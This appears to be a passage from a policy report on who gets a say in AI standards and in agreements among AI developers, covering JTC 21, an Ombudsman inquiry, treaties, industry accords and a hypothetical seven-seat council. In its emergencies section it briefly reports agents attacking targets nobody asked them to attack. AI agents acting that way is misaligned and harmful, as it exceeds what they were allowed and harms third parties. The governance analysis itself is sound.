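National standards organisations vote on JTC 21's standards after agreeing a position in their own committees. Individual members of JTC 21 do not vote, so headcounts matter less than they seem to. Four EU-funded European associations have a legal right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, but they have no vote.

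| Association | Speaks for | Average EU grant per year, for all its standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the group that writes the standards on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a group on making the committee more inclusive |

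The working groups seek consensus, so the associations' experts can change a sentence before anyone votes on it. Some civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights this way. But the work takes a lot of time, and one non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

Large companies can take part in several countries at once. A firm with offices in Dublin, Paris and Berlin can join the Irish, French and German organisations, pay three membership fees and argue for the same position in each. An experienced participant recalled watching experts from seven countries raise their hands to make similar points, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the agreed national position, but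 has considerable say in how firmly to defend it.

National committees are no more balanced than JTC 21. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, civil society made up 4% of the French committee and held two of the 89 places on the British one. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone with an interest in a participating country can comment on a draft standard during a public enquiry near the end of the process, without joining a standards organisation. By then, the experts have usually spent a year or more on the text.

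### What does "risk" mean?

In one dispute, US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt 42001, an AI management standard already published by two worldwide bodies, ISO and IEC. That standard treats risk mainly as risk to an organisation. Under it, the maker of a recruitment program that wrongly rejects women might treat the harm as the chance of a lawsuit and weigh it against expected sales, whereas the AI Act is concerned with the risk to the women.

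After an argument that delayed the work on quality management by more than a year, JTC 21's experts agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission also concluded that 42001 could not satisfy the Act.

Consumers and job applicants benefited from this outcome, but the Commission had the power to decide. A standard it refuses to approve has no legal effect, so the companies had little to gain from winning the argument in the committee. Nobody had this power at the international level, and a participant in both committees said nobody had challenged the definition there.

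Drafting standards in the international committee can still bypass outsiders. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. The consumer and union associations have no automatic right to attend the meetings where experts write those texts, and attending would roughly double their work. Anyone who joins only at the European stage starts from a draft that others have written.

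### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It argued that approved standards become part of EU law, so the Commission should make the process public and ensure balanced membership. It asked for the same rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, including publication of minutes and members' affiliations.

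Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor these bodies' work in detail. The Commission then gave a much fuller account of its role. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems.

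The Commission refused to apply the rules for expert groups because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI developers whose knowledge is needed to write the standards. That is a fair objection to one of the rules, but publishing the names of the experts' employers would not exclude anybody. The Commission replied that it did not hold this information. The online platform shows which national organisation appointed an expert, but not who pays the expert's salary.

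In her decision of 25 November 2026, announced two days later, Anjinho found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives her reasons. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions.

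The Ombudsman assessed how the Commission behaved but did not decide whether industry dominates JTC 21. She also cannot order the Commission to follow her suggestions. The complainants did learn from the Commission's written answers what the funding figures were, which associations participated and that the questionnaire existed.

A similar inquiry into the AI code of practice examined possible gaps between the code and the AI Act, including on reporting energy use, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Anjinho closed it in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

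### The Council of Europe's drafting group

Between 2022 and 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, negotiated the first international treaty on AI and human rights. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members took part, and civil society groups, academics and companies attended as observers.

In January 2023 the negotiating committee moved the drafting to a group that only potential parties to the treaty could attend. The United States had asked for this, reportedly because it did not want to reveal its positions to non-governmental groups. Observers could still speak in the plenary and comment on published drafts, but they missed the bargaining, as observers at the climate talks do.

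Campaigners' main demand was that the treaty bind private companies as firmly as public bodies. The United States wanted to let each country choose. The final text requires countries to address the risks from private companies, but lets them use "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the treaty's obligations. Campaigners also failed to remove a broad exemption for national security.

Open drafting sessions probably would not have changed this result. The EU also wanted to cover companies, and even with a full seat in the negotiations it had to compromise to keep the United States involved. The closed sessions mainly prevented campaigners from telling voters at home, in time to make a difference, what their governments were conceding.

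### The Frontier Model Forum and the US testing framework

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on AI safety, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Of the bodies described here, it is the closest to a standing agreement among competitors. Only companies that develop the most advanced models can join. The founders promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but these advisers would not share control of the Forum.

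The forum publishes papers on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous abilities. In 2025, its members agreed to privately share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities. Secrecy makes sense here because a published weakness would help attackers, but it also means that customers and smaller rivals have to trust that the companies discuss nothing else. Their main protection is antitrust law, whose enforcers don't sit in on the discussions.

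The US government's arrangement is even more secretive. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this works like a licence, although the order says it does not create one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request.

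The participants are the developers and federal officials. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the tests cover, what result would delay a model, or whether the government treats all developers alike. A start-up that suspected favouritism would have no published criteria to check the decision against. Parts of the tests, especially those on weapons and hacking, probably have to stay secret, but the government could still publish the procedure and the list of participants.

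### The UN's Global Dialogue

The United Nations' meeting on AI governance is much more open, but it decides very little. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

All 193 UN member states have a place, including those with no AI industry, and companies, academics and civil society can take part alongside governments. The founding resolution limits the subject to civilian AI. Each meeting ends with a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

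The Dialogue becomes less open when governments have to agree on something. After the second meeting, the co-chairs are to hold intergovernmental consultations to settle common priorities for international AI governance. The resolution tells them to take other participants' contributions into account, but only governments will negotiate the text.

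## What powers would outsiders need in an AI coordination agreement?

To protect themselves in an AI coordination agreement, outsiders would need the power to refuse terms on prices, access and wages, see the documents in time to act on them, and go to court if the parties broke their promises. An ordinary vote on a council of AI developers would not protect them when the developers agreed among themselves. A veto over everything could block an urgent safety measure. Limiting the veto to certain terms would reduce that risk, but somebody would have to decide which terms it covers.

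### What the proposals ask developers to do

*Reconciling Tensions between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies. The most demanding is OpenAI's Assist Clause, a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building human-level AI and to help it instead. Another is the Windfall Clause, under which companies would give away part of any enormous profits. Milder forms include exchanging information, monitoring one another and setting common standards.

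Hua and Belfield looked for ways to make this cooperation lawful in the EU, where a company can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching competition law. EU law allows some agreements that restrict competition if they bring improvements and consumers get a fair share of the benefit. That condition protects consumers but doesn't give them a seat. The companies first judge whether they meet it themselves, and an authority or a court may check years later.

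More recent proposals concern the pace of development. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend under antitrust law than a direct agreement, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

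In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each leading developer admit a permanent team of outside evaluators. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. But the evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, not represent its customers or people who might lose their jobs.

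Amodei thought the most feasible agreement between states was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. Others want to go further. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. A public campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

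That accord is the closest thing so far to a signed pact. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control the accord asks each company to set up: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors. None of the four gives customers, workers or smaller competitors a seat. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

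OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing and incident reports at the developers' expense. They say it is modelled on FINRA, American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that FINRA works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the new authority has no such overseer. FINRA's board also has more public than industry members, which the AI companies could copy without waiting for Congress.

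### Why a pact could concentrate power

A pact between developers gives a few companies a say over when everyone else gets a new technology. Many critics doubt the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse. But even sincere companies could come to like a pact that spared them from competing, so its terms deserve more attention than their motives.

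*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, people could lose influence even if nobody sets out to take it from them. Competition speeds this up, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not.

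This argument supports a pact in one way, since developers who agreed to slow down would face less of that pressure. But it also suggests that outsiders' influence over the pact would shrink with time. Coffee importers and Irish unions had influence because they could withhold something the other parties needed. A union on an AI council could threaten a strike today, but the threat would weaken as AI replaced its members. Kulveit and his co-authors may overestimate how completely AI will replace people. Even so, outsiders would be wise to get their powers in writing while governments and companies still depend on them.

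### A council with seven seats

Suppose five developers set up a council to run their agreement, with one seat for the government and one for an outsider. Each member has one vote. The table shows what happens under three voting rules if the developers vote together.

| Rule | What the developers can pass | Outsider's share of voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Four of seven votes | Anything | None |
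| Six of seven votes | Anything that the government or the outsider also supports | 1/5 |
| Four of seven votes, plus the outsider's consent to terms on price, access or wages | Safety terms alone; the listed terms only with the outsider | None on safety terms, 1/2 on the listed terms |

Under the first rule, the outsider's vote decides the result only if the developers split three to two and the government sides with the two. Otherwise, she can only try to persuade the other members.

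The second rule gives the outsider only the share of voting power that workers have at the ILO's conference when each group votes as a bloc, even though it looks much more protective. The developers can bypass either the outsider or the government by winning over the other.

Requiring six votes protects outsiders, but it also lets any two members block a motion. Two developers that wanted to release a risky model could defeat a testing rule that the other five members supported. Under the first rule, they would need two more votes to do this.

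The third rule avoids this. The outsider can stop the developers from fixing subscription prices, but the developers can still adopt a testing rule over her objection. She can't force a price cut or a testing rule on them, because withholding her consent can only block an agreement.

It also gives developers a reason to capture her. On the listed terms, hers is the only vote they need to win, so the government's vote can't change the outcome. Splitting the job between two outsiders would be safer, with one holding a veto over prices and access and the other a veto over wages. Developers would then have to win over both to get a package that hurt customers and workers. The council could also require the government's consent to the listed terms, so that one captured representative could not approve a cartel alone.

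### How to disguise a price term

Suppose the council requires business customers to pass a $2 million security audit before they can use the most capable models. The audit might keep the models away from thieves. It would cost 0.2% of revenue for a bank with $1 billion in revenue, but 50% for a start-up with $4 million. If the start-up competes with the developers, the developers gain from keeping it out, whatever reason they give for the audit.

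Developers could easily disguise a deal to hold down wages by promising not to hire one another's safety researchers, supposedly to stop secrets from leaking, and then paying those researchers less. They could also exchange release dates so that everyone can prepare for new risks, and then use the dates to avoid launching competing products at the same time.

To decide which terms need the outsider's consent, the council would do better to ask whether a cheaper or less exclusive measure would give the same protection. If a $50,000 check would stop the same thieves, the $2 million audit needs consent. Asking only whether a term affects prices or access would give the outsider a veto over almost every safety measure, since even a pause leaves customers with fewer products. Looking only at the stated purpose would be no better, because the developers would call every term a safety term.

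Someone has to decide which terms need consent, and none of the council's members is a good choice. The developers would choose too few terms, and the outsider too many. The government has its own interests. Austin argues that the White House accord lets the administration approve the coordination it likes and threaten antitrust action against the rest.

An independent panel chosen before any dispute arose might do better. It could consist of a competition economist, a security engineer and a retired judge. The panel would need the power to bind the council, which ICANN's arbitrators lacked when they ruled on .org prices. That power would make the panel itself an obvious target for capture. It might also be hard to find a security engineer who understood the newest models and had never worked for a developer.

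Developers could also put a good testing rule and a harmful access rule to a single vote. The outsider would then look irresponsible if she voted against them. Separate votes would help, although the developers could still privately agree to support the testing rule only if the access rule passed.

### Secrets and emergencies

Some council papers, such as a description of how a model broke into a bank, would be dangerous in the wrong hands. One answer is to give the outsiders' representative a security clearance. British courts do something similar with special advocates, lawyers who examine secret evidence for people who cannot see it. But once a special advocate has seen the evidence, she usually can't discuss the case with the person she represents without permission. Under a similar rule, a cleared consumer representative could read about a new restriction but couldn't ask a small software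 company how the restriction would affect its business.

Clearance can also favour those who already have influence. American trade negotiators let cleared advisers read confidential draft agreements, and the Washington Post found in 2014 that about 85% of these advisers represented companies or trade associations. A government that dislikes a representative may also be able to take away her clearance.

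The council could publish its minutes after a delay of, say, six months, with the dangerous details removed, so that the public could judge its work. By then, customers would have paid higher bills for six months under a bad price agreement. Members might also speak less frankly, as US interest-rate setters did once they knew that transcripts would be published. But price and wage terms seldom need secrecy, so the council could publish them before they took effect.

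Some decisions can't wait for a consultation. Amodei's essay describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. If that happened again on a larger scale, the developers might need to act together within hours. The council could let an emergency measure start at once, but have it expire after 14 days unless the outsider agreed to extend it or the panel found it was purely a safety measure.

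Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. An AI council could limit the number of renewals, but the developers might then declare a slightly different emergency. The outsider would need the right to challenge the new declaration before the panel.

### Expertise and borders

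If the developers say that a restriction is technically necessary, a consumer representative may have no way to check. She needs her own experts, with funding that the developers can't cut off when they dislike the advice. Embedded evaluators could help if they had permission to answer her questions. But few people understand the most advanced models, and many of those people have worked for a developer or hope to. The evaluators also depend on the developers for access.

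A single representative could use AI tools to compare two drafts of a 300-page document in minutes and find the sentence that changed. The tools would not find an agreement that the developers never wrote down. Many of the best tools come from the companies she is supposed to check, so she could run a model with downloadable weights on her own computers, which would also protect the council's secrets. She would still have to read the important clauses herself.

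People outside the developers' home countries are in an even weaker position. An American pact could put a call-centre worker in Manila out of a job, and she can't vote for the government that sits on the council. Regional representatives could share the outsider seat or take turns holding it. Security clearance is a serious obstacle, because the US government would hesitate to show American AI secrets to a representative from another country and would almost certainly refuse to show them to one from China. The regions might also disagree. A country short of doctors could welcome an early release that a country with many call-centre workers wanted to delay.

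### Who would choose the outsiders?

Appointment is the fastest method and can put an expert in the seat. But it also lets the appointing authority choose someone agreeable, as the Irish government could when it replaced the community groups that had rejected its national agreement. If the developers, or a government that favours fast development, made the appointment, the seat would probably be worth little.

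If unions and consumer groups nominate the representative, she has an organisation that can brief and dismiss her, as the ILO's worker delegates do. But unorganised people have no group to nominate a representative for them. Nomination would therefore work better if worker groups first received the funding that New America recommends.

A global election would be clearly appealing, but ICANN's attempt in 2000 drew only 34,000 voters. In an election for an AI council, a developer with hundreds of millions of users could also promote its favourite candidate through its chatbot, a problem ICANN did not have.

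Random selection avoids campaigning. Organisers of a citizens' assembly invite people by lottery, then pick from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Members hear from experts, deliberate and vote. A company can't easily win over members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be.

Such assemblies can handle difficult subjects. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 randomly selected residents to review its voting system, and they recommended a new one. Almost 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, but it needed 60%. In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a judge as chair, recommended that the country liberalise its abortion law, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

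Assemblies have less effect when politicians are free to ignore them. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In early 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response about 3 out of 10 on average.

Random selection has also gone wrong. In 2018 the Irish assembly had to remove seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. Even when the lottery is run properly, people with time and confidence are more likely to accept, and the organisers still choose the experts.

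Citizens' assemblies on AI suggest that laypeople can make careful distinctions. In 2019, two British citizens' juries considered whether accuracy or the ability to explain decisions mattered more in AI systems that could not have both. Most jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people to advise on the EU's approach to AI. The juries and the Belgian panel only gave advice, and none of them had to decide anything within days or handle a developer's secrets.

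Some organisers have tried random selection across borders. In 2021 the Global Assembly chose places around the world by lottery and recruited 100 people from them to discuss climate change. It showed that a small worldwide assembly is possible, but the governments at that year's climate conference had no duty to follow its advice.

An AI council would probably need more than one of these methods. A citizens' assembly could meet once a year to say which harms the outsiders' representative should refuse to accept. Consumer groups and unions could nominate a representative with the experience to spot a disguised price term. The next assembly could question her about her decisions and remove her. Landemore's proposed assembly would go further and decide how fast AI should develop, though it would be better suited to planning the next two years than to decisions about the next two days.

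### Could the veto block a safety measure?

Suppose a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the developers agree to sell such models only to approved laboratories. This term is a safety measure, but it also determines who gets access. If the outsider withholds consent because the approved list leaves out universities in poor countries, the models may stay on sale to everyone.

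Each developer could still withdraw its own model. Felstead notes that purely voluntary pauses raise little antitrust concern, because the competitors have made no agreement. But a company that acted alone could lose customers to a less careful rival, which the pact was meant to prevent. The 14-day emergency rule would solve much of this problem. The panel could also approve the restriction and send back only the list of laboratories.

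Some delay would remain, which is worth accepting only if developers would often propose terms that served themselves. Nobody has data on this for AI, since no binding agreement exists. The history of cartels suggests that the temptation to do so would be strong once the developers were meeting regularly.

### Would a seat make a bad pact look good?

Companies that already consult outsiders mostly do so to serve their own interests. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared 56 guidance documents with what AI practitioners reported in 130 survey responses and ten interviews. The documents recommend involving outsiders to share power and allow public scrutiny, among other aims. The practitioners said their consultation served commercial priorities, such as pleasing customers and complying with the law. The sample was not random,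 and the study covers product design rather than agreements between rivals. It still suggests that developers left to design the outsider seat would ask for useful feedback but keep control over decisions.

The seat would be most harmful if it gave the developers legal protection, allowing them to answer an antitrust complaint by pointing out that a consumer representative had been present. To prevent this, the agreement could include a term that her presence, and even her vote, is no defence in court. She would also need the right to publish her reasons for dissenting, with only the dangerous details removed.

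Developers would object that they can't risk joining a pact that a court might later find illegal. The risk is real, since a losing company could owe three times the damage it caused. A competition authority could reduce that risk by reviewing specific terms in advance and, after hearing from the outsider, approving them for a year.

### Why not leave it to courts and legislatures?

Many competition experts would rather rely on existing institutions. In the November survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One feared that if agencies excused harm to competition on safety grounds, they would soon have to consider many other social goals. Another preferred regulating AI in advance, because the developers had already shown they had little incentive to keep the public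 safe.

Courts and authorities can impose penalties that outsiders with a seat could not, and people can turn to them without being invited, as the four AI subscribers did. But lawsuits are slow. Hua and Belfield cite a British claim against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers, worth up to £14 billion. It began in 2016 and settled for £200 million in 2025, and an AI pact could form and dissolve several times in nine years.

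Competition law also does little for a bystander who fears an accident, since she has bought nothing and so paid no inflated price. Enforcers may also have other aims. Austin reports that an FTC official described the agency's goal as winning the AI race. Ferguson, whose agency is investigating several of the companies, also sits on the task force that manages the government's relations with them.

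Legislatures have a better claim to speak for everyone. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. In September, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department for AI (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). But Felstead thought a law requiring pauses was unlikely in the near term. Even if Congress passed one, someone would still have to set the tests and decide when a pause should end, and the developers would want to take part in those decisions.

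If a law sets the limits and an authority can punish collusion, the outsider only has to read the terms before they take effect and tell the authority about any that look illegal. The agreement's confidentiality clause would have to explicitly allow such reports. Otherwise, she could find out that the developers were fixing prices and be forbidden to report it.
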